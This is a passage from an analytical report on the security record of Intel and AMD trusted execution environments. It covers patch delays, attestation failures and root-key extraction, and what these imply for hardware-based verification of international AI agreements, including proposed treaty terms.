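The flaw was under embargo for more than two-thirds of the 359 days, so Intel and the researchers knew about it while customers did not. Other embargoes have varied widely in length. Downfall's lasted nearly 12 months, while the one on MilanLaunchy, an attack on AMD's EPYC 7003 chips, lasted 126 days. AMD first set that embargo to end on 24 February 2026, then extended it to 12 May because the flaw also affected some workstation processors.

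Publication made the situation worse for a while. According to SGX.Fail, the public attack code could expose an enclave's signing keys, yet Intel's attestation service still rated vulnerable machines as trusted two months later. Intel had planned the TCB recovery for seven months after publication. It brought the date forward by 98 days for some platforms only after van Schaik and colleagues reported their attack on the Secret Network, so at least part of the original delay was Intel's choice.

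Intel says it waits to enforce a fix because immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of a service's users, whose machines had not yet received the update. Problems with the fix can add to the delay. Intel planned to start enforcing an earlier batch of updates on 19 July 2022, then moved the target to no later than 18 April 2023, citing feedback from partners and malfunctions on some products.

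### How long firmware takes to arrive

The best evidence on the fifth stage comes from the *SGX.Fail* survey. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. They searched the files themselves for microcode because the manufacturers' release notes were unreliable. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which roughly 5,300 were the first to fix one of six serious SGX flaws on a particular product. The six included Foreshadow, the 2019 data-sampling attacks, CacheOut, Crosstalk and PLATYPUS.

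The researchers also measured how quickly microcode, whether or not it fixed a security flaw, spread from one manufacturer's BIOS to the others'.

| What the researchers timed | Fastest median | Slowest median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX fixes, from publication of the flaw | HP, 25 days | Lenovo, 125 days | 52 days |
| All Intel microcode, from its first appearance in any BIOS update | HP and MSI, 37 days | Lenovo, 329 days | 61 days |
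| All AMD microcode, from its first appearance in any BIOS update | MSI, about 70 days | Lenovo, 1,043 days | 98 days |

The 52-day figure is for the median manufacturer, and half of that manufacturer's products waited longer. Some products had a fix before publication, while others waited many months. For comparison, van Schaik and colleagues cite a finding that 78.8% of software vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public.

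The true delays were probably longer than these figures suggest. The study assumes that every product that could get a fix had one by the end of the survey, so it leaves out products that never got one. It also measures when an update became available and could not track how many owners installed it. BIOS updates are usually manual, and a failed update can damage the motherboard, so many owners probably never installed the updates.

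Other limits could bias the result in either direction. Manufacturers sometimes delete old updates, which can make a fix seem to have been released later than it was. The researchers had to trust the upload dates on the manufacturers' websites, and they may have missed microcode in files with unusual formats. CacheOut was an outlier because Intel released the fix about three months after acknowledging the flaw.

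The gap between 61 and 98 days is weak evidence about Intel and AMD themselves. The count starts when new microcode first appears in any manufacturer's BIOS, so it excludes the time the chip maker took to write the fix. Van Schaik and colleagues don't know why AMD's microcode spread more slowly, and they suspect their method exaggerates Lenovo's AMD figure.

The delay matters more when new flaws arrive often. Suppose flaws arrive independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and each leaves a product without a fix for $d$ years. At a random moment, the chance that the product has at least one published flaw with no fix available is

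$$P(\text{at least one open flaw}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda d}$$

With two SGX attacks a year and 52 days each, a typical SGX machine would have spent about a quarter of its life exposed to at least one disclosed attack that had no fix yet, even if its owner had installed every update on the day it came out.

Operating-system updates were sometimes much faster. Microsoft released Windows updates for three of the six flaws within a week of publication and took 50 to 83 days for the other three. These updates protected the machine's owner but could not restore the machine's attestation status, so a remote verifier could not confirm the fix.

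### Secret Network and PowerDVD

The Secret Network and PowerDVD both relied on SGX attestation, and both failed. The Secret Network rejected machines that Intel's service rated as out of date, but for ÆPIC Leak that rating came too late. PowerDVD received correct ratings but accepted outdated machines anyway.

All the Secret Network's enclaves shared a master key, the consensus seed, which had not changed since the network began. To get it, an attacker had to join with a vulnerable machine before the network closed registration, which took no special skill, and then extract the seed from the copy on that machine. The extraction took expertise, but the attacker could do it at any time after joining.

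Van Schaik and colleagues confirmed the problem on 1 October 2022, and the developers froze registration three days later. Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine in the 56 days between publication and the freeze could still carry out the second part of the attack at any time afterwards. Intel's later fix did not prevent this, because an attacker has no reason to patch a machine that already holds the key. The developers estimated that about 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. SGX.Fail points out that this estimate misses attackers who avoided leaving a registration record on the blockchain.

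The network later switched to a new seed, but this protected only new transactions. The old ones remain encrypted on a public blockchain, where anyone who has the old seed, or later extracts it, can read them. Users' past balances and transfers may therefore be permanently exposed, although the flaw did not let anyone steal ordinary funds or create new ones. The damage would have been smaller if the developers had used several keys instead of one master key, as van Schaik and colleagues recommend, or had stopped accepting new machines as soon as the flaw became public.

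CyberLink sold PowerDVD to ordinary people, few of whom would update a BIOS to watch a film. It therefore supplied disc keys even to machines that Intel's service rated as out of date, so CyberLink's service accepted the researchers' forged reports from an unpatched Skylake chip. The researchers used the disc keys they obtained to play a protected disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux machine without SGX.

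SGX.Fail expected PowerDVD to keep accepting unpatched machines. It suggested that PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, instead give small groups of users different keys, so that it could identify and revoke a leaked one. This would limit the damage when a machine fails, without preventing the failure. The approach works well for films, where a few leaks are tolerable, but it would help much less if an inspector needed to know whether one particular machine was cheating.

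### Faster updates and a longer grace period at Intel

Intel has since made many updates easier to install. On newer machines, the operating system can load microcode and then have the processor attest to the new version, provided it first closes every enclave. A similar feature lets a host replace the TDX module without shutting down the protected virtual machines. Either method can install an update without the server maker's involvement, if the host's software supports it.

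Intel's list of repairs from February 2024 to February 2026 gives the method for each one. Many fixes still need a new BIOS.

| Server family | Repairs | Possible without a new BIOS | Need a new BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice Lake | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sapphire Rapids | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Emerald Rapids | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Xeon 6, Sierra Forest | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Xeon 6, Granite Rapids | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Of the 43 repairs for the four TDX families, 15 still depend on the server maker. Several repairs often arrive in one round, and a single BIOS fix is enough to delay the whole round.

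Enforcement became slower despite faster installation. A verifier checks a machine against signed data from Intel that lists which versions are secure. Beekman (2025), of the security company Fortanix, explains in *Act now* that Intel keeps more than one edition of this data valid at a time. The editions used to be at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to six months after the recovery of March 2024 and to 12 months after the recovery of November 2024. A verifier had no reliable way to tell the editions apart, so a host could present the older one and hide missing updates for up to a year.

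Fortanix sells attestation services, so it has an interest in publicising the problem, but Intel confirms the 12-month delay. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, says that verifiers can request "early" data at publication or "standard" data a year later. A verifier that doesn't choose gets the standard data. Since April 2025, Intel has also published signed numbers that identify each edition of the data, so a verifier can require a recent one.

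On 10 February 2026, Intel published TDX fixes for the five flaws from Google's second review, including the one that allowed a full takeover. The standard data will not require them until 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier that keeps the default will rate a TDX host without the fixes as up to date. Intel started five recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, never more than about nine months apart, so a verifier on the 12-month default is always at least one round behind.

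Choosing the early data closes this gap but can reject honest owners who have not had time to patch. Intel's own mistakes can also cause honest owners to be rejected. Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that in 2025 Intel's service required a BIOS update from some machines when new microcode from the operating system should have been enough. A failed attestation therefore does not prove that the owner neglected a patch, and an inspector would need a procedure for resolving disputes.

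### AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall

AMD's most recent repairs are still under way. According to The Hacker News, AMD gives 12 August 2026 as the date of its new SEV firmware for the Mior attack and its new microcode for the Skyfall attack, three months before the attacks became public. AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware, a larger package they use to build BIOS updates, in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Fixes for embedded chips are due later.

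| Step | Skyfall | Mior |
|---|---|---|
| First fix from AMD | Microcode, 12 August 2026 | SEV firmware, 12 August 2026 |
| Publication of the attack | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Platform firmware to server makers | November 2026 | December 2026 |
| BIOS update for customers | After the server maker's own tests | After the server maker's own tests |

The embargo on Mior ended before server makers were due to receive the full package. If they take 98 days, the median for AMD microcode in the firmware study, customers will get the BIOS update in March or April 2027. This estimate is rough because the study measured from a different starting point and urgent security fixes are usually released faster.

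Large cloud companies may not have to wait as long, because AMD's chips can load new SEV firmware and microcode while the system is running, as well as from the BIOS at start-up. But AMD tells customers to get the BIOS update, and an owner who wants to exploit Mior would not install any update. A remote verifier remains exposed until it stops accepting the old firmware version.

### Root keys that a patch cannot replace

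Some breaks make even a fully enforced update useless. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes the clearest case, an attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) chips.

SEV and SEV-ES used one fixed attestation key per chip. An owner could reinstall old, vulnerable firmware, steal the key and then claim to run any version. SEV-SNP's separate key for each firmware version was supposed to prevent this. The chip starts from a secret root seed and applies a one-way hash function $H$ repeatedly, so that the seed for version $v$ is

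$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_v = H(s_{v+1})$$

The chip hashes the root seed 245 times to produce version 10's seed and 244 times to produce version 11's. Someone with version 11's seed can compute version 10's by hashing it once more, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 11's seed from version 10's. The real design repeats this chain for three layers of firmware and microcode, and all of it depends on the root seed staying secret.

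The researchers obtained the root seed by combining two attacks. MilanLaunchy let them run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor through a flaw in start-up code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. AMD had responded in 2021 with new firmware and a higher version number, so that a verifier could recognise and reject the vulnerable firmware. AMD had also protected the fuses that store the chip's secrets against reading but not adequately against writing, which BadFuse then exploited. With the root seed, an attacker can compute the key for every firmware version, including those AMD has not released.

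The researchers reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak, because the 2021 response depended on attestation to reveal which firmware a machine was running, and BadFuse lets the owner forge that information.

The paper suggests several defences for future chips, such as proper write protection for the fuses. Another is to include a measurement of the firmware in the key, so that altered firmware would produce a wrong key. AMD could then no longer issue several firmware releases under one version number. Neither defence helps with chips already in use. A verifier's only safe response is to stop trusting attestation from any Zen 3 machine that a potential cheat has controlled, whatever version it reports.

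In a narrower case the same year, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced on 31 March that he had extracted a key from an Intel Gemini Lake processor. The key decrypts the secret on which each such chip's SGX protection depends. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical access to machines that lacked updates and had incorrect factory settings, and that the work built on flaws it had already fixed, some dating from 2017. Intel promised to add a warning to its attestation data for these chips. The warning lets verifiers decide whether to trust Gemini Lake, but it cannot make the key secret again.

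### Hardware past its support date

Vendors can also stop fixing hardware before people stop using it. Skylake never received a fix for Downfall because its support had ended, while the seven later families in the *SGX.Fail* survey all received one within two months of publication. Every Skylake machine still in use therefore has a publicly known flaw that can expose encryption keys.

Intel ends support in two steps. After the first date, it stops providing updates to the general market but may sell extended servicing. After the second, it no longer checks the product for vulnerabilities or updates it. From the next TCB recovery onwards, verifiers that request the newest attestation data then stop getting a positive result for the product. A verifier that uses the default setting could accept an unsupported chip for another year.

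The second date also makes the public record harder to interpret. Intel may leave unsupported processors out of its list of repairs and may not evaluate whether new flaws affect them, so an old chip's absence from an advisory could mean either that it is unaffected or that Intel didn't check.

Intel has also changed its plans for SGX. An undated Intel support page said the company had no plans to deprecate SGX on its Xeon Scalable server processors. In October 2026 Intel announced that Diamond Rapids, sold as Xeon 7, would be the last family with SGX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes this as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines.

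Diamond Rapids is due to launch in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*). Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. If the same limit applies to Diamond Rapids, a server bought at launch could have only three to six years of SGX support. TDX currently uses an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports, so Intel will presumably need to replace that enclave in later chips. The replacement would be new code with no security record, in the most sensitive part of the system.

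## What the record predicts for AI verification hardware

If AI verification hardware holds up about as well as commercial TEEs have, someone will know of an unrepaired flaw in it more than half the time. Its first serious break will probably come before the new chips have replaced the old ones. How much this matters depends on what an inspector uses the hardware to prove, because a break can ruin one kind of check and leave another intact.

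### What each proposal asks of the hardware

The most ambitious proposals would have AI chips report what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that sign a certificate for each job, stating, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. A secure start-up process would stop the owner from running a job without producing a certificate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler version that only counts computation. It needs a meter that the owner can't alter and a private key that the owner can't read.

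Forged attestation defeats both versions, because the owner can sign certificates for work that never happened and hide the real work. Altered execution is nearly as bad, since the owner could change the meter's count before the chip signs it. Leaks matter less, because the owner already has the model and the data.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest evaluating models inside a TEE so that neither side sees the other's sensitive material. If the TEE leaked the test questions, a developer could train a model to pass. TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts from access patterns alone, so even the mildest grade of break could expose the questions.

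Location reporting asks less of the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so with $c$ for the speed of light, a reply that takes time $t$ comes from a chip no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of that server, and using several servers can narrow the area. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

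An owner who copies a chip's private key to another device can answer from wherever that device is. Mior makes a genuine chip sign false reports but does not extract its key, so it would not let the owner do this if the chip signed with its own fixed key. It would if software inside the TEE answered with a key it had generated, because malicious software could send that key to another device.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more complete design, called a FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a separate guarantee processor, and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. The guarantee processor could verify claims about the chip's work or block work that broke agreed rules. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the private key and, optionally,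 disable the chip permanently. Someone trying to cheat would need a flaw in the guarantee processor or a way through the enclosure that its sensors miss.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops after a set amount of work unless it receives a new signed licence. The chip needs only the regulator's public key to check a licence, so the owner can't evade the limit by reading the chip's memory and has to alter the meter or the mechanism that slows or stops the chip.

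| Proposal | What has to hold | Mildest break that defeats it | Chips the owner must break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Private key, meter and complete records | Altered execution | Those that do the hidden work |
| Secret model tests | Confidential questions | Access patterns | One |
| Location reporting | Private key | Reading secrets, if they include the key | Each chip moved |
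| Licences | Meter and slowdown mechanism | Altered execution | Each chip used without a licence |
| FlexHEG | Enclosure and guarantee processor | Altered execution on the guarantee processor | One to steal a model, many to train one |

The property in the last column affects how easily an inspector could catch a cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that one compromised device may be enough to extract a protected model, while secretly training a large one would require compromising many. For limits on cluster size, however, O'Gara and colleagues warn that the owner could need to compromise only a few chips, which could then pass training results between clusters that should be separate.

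Researchers disagree about how close AI verification hardware is to being ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes TEEs and related technologies as already providing, or close to providing, several governance functions. Ansari thinks workload attestation on AI chips still needs research, and considers current GPU features better suited to checking a single GPU than a training run across thousands. Ansari's view fits the security record better, because commercial hardware can already produce attestation signatures but has not reliably stopped owners from forging them.

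### How much of the time a flaw is open

An inspector needs to know what share of the time the hardware has at least one unfixed flaw that someone knows about. The formula applied earlier to late BIOS updates gives this share as $1 - e^{-\lambda d}$, where $\lambda$ is the number of independent flaws a year and $d$ is the average number of years each stays open.

Skylake had nine flaws within Intel's threat model in the eight years to 2023, or 1.1 a year. The median wait for a BIOS update after publication was 52 days. At those rates, a machine would have at least one published but unpatched flaw 15% of the time. But the researchers and the vendor know about a flaw before it is published. ÆPIC Leak was under embargo for 247 days, and if every flaw had an embargo that long, the share of time with at least one known, unpatched flaw would rise to 60%.

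The 60% depends on some rough assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the calculation | Share of time with an open flaw |
|---|---|
| None: 1.1 flaws a year, each open for 299 days | 60% |
| Skylake's rate at the low end of its 95% interval | 34% |
| Skylake's rate at the high end | 83% |
| Rate counted only from 2018, when the attacks began | 71% |
| All the flaws of one year arrive together | 40% |
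| Embargo of 126 days, as for MilanLaunchy | 42% |
| Embargo of nearly 12 months, as for Downfall | About 71% |
| Average wait for an update of 75 days, not 52 | 63% |

Clustering lowers the share because the open periods overlap. Skylake's nine flaws appeared in five different years, so treating each year's flaws as simultaneous leaves only five arrivals. Using a median for the wait understates the share, because the formula needs an average and a few very late products pull the average above the median. If the waits followed an exponential distribution, a median of 52 days would mean an average of 75 days. The length of the embargo matters much more, but ÆPIC Leak is only one example and did not affect Skylake.

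A reasonable planning range is therefore one-third to four-fifths of the time. Other products and grades of break give different figures. The last column below keeps the 247-day embargo but replaces the 52-day wait with 12 months, which is how long unpatched machines can still pass attestation after a fix when Intel's default attestation data is used. The figures exclude physical attacks.

| Breaks counted | Per year | Open for 299 days each | Open for 612 days each |
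|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, forged attestation, 2018–2023 | 0.3 | 24% | 43% |
| TDX, all grades, since 2024 | 1.7 | 75% | 94% |
| SEV-SNP, forged attestation, since 2024 | 1.7 | 75% | 94% |
| SEV-SNP, all grades, since 2024 | 4.1 | 97% | Over 99% |

The SGX row is encouraging for a check that only forged attestation can defeat, but the SEV-SNP row is not. The SGX figure comes from just two attacks, Foreshadow and CacheOut with SGAxe, so it could easily be too low.

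A particular government's chance of being able to cheat may be higher or lower than these percentages. A government that learns of flaws only from publications has less opportunity than the 60% figure, because it doesn't know about them during the embargo. A government that finds flaws itself has more. All nine of Skylake's flaws were in the chip on the day it went on sale, so a sufficiently skilled owner could have exploited at least one of them at any time. The formula also fails for flaws that nobody can repair. An owner willing to fit a memory interposer can always break into current TDX and SEV-SNP servers.

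### First breaks and deployment times

Writers on AI verification often present hardware as robust but slow to arrive, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for them to make up most of the chip stock.

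Ansari cites 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before deployment is wide enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a claim that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing FlexHEG prototypes. A prototype would still need testing and mass production.

Lead times start at the decision to build the hardware, but time to first break starts at launch, so only the deployment phase overlaps with the period when outsiders can attack the product. If deployment takes four years, a design that lasts the median two years breaks halfway through. Only about 18% of the TEE designs studied would last more than three years, though that estimate is based on seven products. A retrofit that owners could install within a year would be more likely to be in place before the first break, since about 71% of designs lasted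 more than a year.

If the hardware is broken during deployment, the manufacturer can correct the chips it hasn't made yet. But Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers typically can't fix hardware-level flaws after production, and that replacing four million Nvidia H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the normal replacement of AI chips could help security. They assume that chips last about three years, or that buyers upgrade every two, so attackers would have to start again with each generation if it fixed the previous one's flaws. TEE generations have only partly met this condition. New Intel chips usually resisted attacks that had already been published but not later ones, and StackWarp exploited a setting present in five AMD generations. Replacing chips therefore removes known flaws much more reliably than unknown ones.

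Their other suggestion, using several chip designs, would limit how many chips a single flaw affects. This conflicts with the FlexHEG proposal for a standardised guarantee processor that every party can inspect. Each design would also probably get less scrutiny.

### The case for expecting repeated failure

Baker and colleagues make the strongest case that, without a major effort, verification features built into AI chips will continue to have irreparable design flaws that let owners get around them. They partly blame incentives, since security can reduce a chip's performance or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. Hardware experts told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no bug bounty programme. In an agreement between rivals, the inspector may also distrust the company that made the chip.

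The blog Unmitigated Risk also describes a pattern of failure, with more vulnerabilities recorded every year and a hardware root of trust that has proved secure for only a limited time, although the blog's author still believes in the technology. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers.

The history of first breaks supports this forecast. All five TEE designs from Intel and AMD had a serious public break within about three years of launch, and several of the repairs lasted only 10 to 16 months. But some of the claims are too strong. TEE.fail did not forge AMD's attestation, and it got around Nvidia's protection by attacking an Intel processor. A cumulative list of vulnerabilities can only grow, so its growth alone doesn't show that products are getting worse.

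Some repairs have also lasted. AMD's ownership table stopped software from swapping memory pages, and as of early December 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a software attack that forged TDX attestation. An inspector should expect any commercial TEE to break at some point, but the break may not defeat the check the inspector relies on. The case for expecting failure is strongest for workload certificates, which depend on nearly everything in the chip working correctly.

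### Whether small, dedicated devices would do better

Aarne and Petrie argue that commercial security features are a poor guide to how secure purpose-built ones would be. Commercial designers usually plan for weaker attackers and hurry to beat competitors, and buyers can't easily judge how secure the product is. An open design that experts from rival countries reviewed line by line could be considerably more secure. If the countries didn't trust each other enough for that, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results.

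Baker and colleagues also see advantages in separating the verification hardware from the AI chip, so that engineers can optimise each for its own job. Scher and Thiergart add that a separate processor needs far less performance than the AI chip, so its designers face much less pressure to trade security for speed.

The published attacks partly support this argument. Seven of the ten in-scope SGX attacks read data from caches, buffers or registers that the enclave shared with the owner's software. A guarantee processor that ran only its own firmware would share none of these. Researchers have publicly forged attestation in ten ways since 2024, five of which involved tampering with the memory modules or their connection to the processor. An enclosure that worked as intended would have prevented all five.

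The other five exploited AMD's Secure Processor, a small processor dedicated to security. In most of these attacks, the owner controlled how data travelled between the Secure Processor and memory. In another, the weakness was in start-up code that AMD couldn't change after manufacture. A guarantee processor could have either problem, and it would have to handle all the traffic of a fast AI chip. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much this would reduce performance.

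Evidence from other security hardware is mixed too. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component dedicated to security, despite its high certification. One expert told them that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained. But Baker and colleagues also cite the iPhone as a product that improved. Public methods for bypassing its secure start-up were common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 they worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update.

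The enclosure is even harder to assess. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and its enclosure has to let the heat out. They add that even a low false-alarm rate could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras.

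A well-designed dedicated device should be harder to break than a commercial TEE, mainly because it exposes less to the owner's software and tools. But no FlexHEG has yet faced years of attack by outsiders, so nobody knows how much harder it would be. Until one has, the commercial record is the safer basis for planning.

### Whether planned recovery is enough

A break may be tolerable if the inspector can recover from it. *AGAPECert* (2022), a proposal for certifying computations on private data, records the hardware's patch level in each certificate so that when someone finds a flaw, the regulator can discount certificates from vulnerable versions or have the owner repeat the computation under supervision. The paper concludes that side-channel flaws in TEEs therefore have little effect on the system.

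Petrie and colleagues would also force owners to update. For example, the guarantee processor would have to install new firmware every three months or block the chip from working. They expect occasional flaws in early systems, and count on inspections, whistleblowers and espionage to make those flaws hard to exploit. Ansari argues that the right standard is the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on evidence of tampering rather than on tamper-proof equipment.

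Forced updates would solve the problem of owners not installing fixes. PowerDVD kept accepting unpatched machines because its customers would not update them, and owners have a much stronger reason to install a fix if their chip stops working without it. However, forced updates would not shorten the embargo, which accounts for 247 of the 299 days in the calculation above.

A recorded patch level is reliable evidence only while the attestation key is secret. *AGAPECert* assumes that nobody can forge a report from the latest version until a new vulnerability is published, but an attacker can exploit a vulnerability before then. TEE.fail forged reports from a fully patched machine, and on AMD's Zen 3, the extracted root seed makes every version number unreliable as evidence.

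The median in-scope SGX flaw was 4.5 years old when researchers published it, longer than the three-year life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. A typical flaw could therefore also cast doubt on every report a chip had ever signed. To check those reports, the inspector would need evidence that didn't depend on the chip. The inspector could re-run random segments of a training run on trusted computers and compare the results, as Baker and colleagues describe, but only if the owner has kept the data and the intermediate versions of the model.

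Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that no single one has to be perfect. Besides the chips' own features, these are network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Suppose the chips have an exploitable flaw 60% of the time, and two other layers would each miss a violation half the time. If the layers are independent, a violation at a random moment escapes all three with probability

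$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

The two 50% figures are only illustrations. Baker and colleagues also expect that, until much more research is done, owners will be able to get around the taps and sensors too. Still, planned recovery has the best support in the record, if the inspector has other evidence to rely on while the hardware is broken.

### What the public record cannot show

The public record comes mostly from academics with limited time and money who want to publish. It can't show what an intelligence agency has found and kept secret. Ansari expects states with specialised laboratories to be able to open chips, probe their circuits and edit them with ion beams, but doubts that they could do this to thousands of chips. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during manufacture the more serious threat.

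That doubt is reasonable for laboratory attacks but not for cheaper ones. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. Parts for one DDRop device per server, at $159 each, would cost about $2 million, compared with $3 billion for the GPUs at $30,000 each. The owner could afford the parts but would still have to install the devices and hide them from inspectors.

The record also contains no test of a sealed verification device against attack by an owner who has had it for years. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to attack chips are getting cheaper, so a device that is safe when installed may not stay safe. According to Ansari, the security features on Nvidia's H100 suit clouds shared by many customers and do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

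Inspections could compensate for some of this if tampering leaves traces. If inspectors take apart a random fraction $q$ of the devices, their chance of finding at least one of $n$ altered devices is

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for newly made devices and suggest testing one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching an owner who altered one device, rising to 63% if the owner altered 1,000 and 99% if the owner altered 5,000. Sampling is therefore a good defence against secret large-scale training but almost useless against the theft of one model. It also fails against attacks that use only software, which leave nothing for an inspector to find inside the machine.

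### Terms for a treaty

The delays and failures so far suggest what an agreement would have to settle in advance.

1. **Disclosure.** Chip makers and member states would report any flaw to a technical secretariat within days. The secretariat would tell inspectors which versions to distrust but not how the attack works, so that they could increase other checks during the embargo. A state that finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, and nobody could reliably verify that it hadn't. The treaty should therefore also support outside researchers. Aarne and Petrie propose giving them randomly selected devices to attack.

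2. **Patch deadlines.** The deadline should run from the private report to the day verifiers reject unpatched machines, since a deadline for releasing the patch alone would leave out the slow later stages. At Skylake's rate of 1.1 flaws a year, keeping the open share below 10% would allow only 34 days. ÆPIC Leak took 359. A limit of 120 days would be more realistic and would cut the open share from 60% to 31%. Owners would need to receive updates directly, without waiting for server makers.

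3. **Re-attestation.** After each deadline, every chip would have to produce a fresh report with a new key and the latest version number. Inspectors would have to use the newest reference data, not Intel's year-old default. They would also review earlier reports from the affected versions, so owners would have to keep enough training records for spot checks. A failed report should trigger an investigation, not an automatic finding of guilt, because Intel's own service has wrongly rejected properly patched machines.

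4. **Replacement.** Some events should end reliance on a chip altogether, such as the loss of its root secret, a serious flaw that no update can fix, or the end of the vendor's support. The treaty should say how soon the owner must replace the hardware, who pays, and how inspectors will monitor the machines in the meantime. Until then, the chips should count as unmonitored.

5. **Physical access.** No patch stops a memory interposer, so agreements that use current servers would need seals, cameras and random inspections from the start.

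Replacement terms will be easier to agree on if the verification hardware is separate from the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which the security hardware adds 5% to the chip's cost. At that rate, replacing only the security hardware for four million $30,000 GPUs would cost $6 billion, compared with $120 billion for replacing the GPUs. This saving disappears if opening the enclosure disables the chip, so the design would need a way for both sides to open it together without disabling the chip.

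Rival states have developed verification methods together before. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for monitoring limits on nuclear tests. In a similar trial for AI hardware, specialists from each side could attack the same devices before either government relied on them. The trial should last at least two years, the median time before a TEE design's first serious public break.
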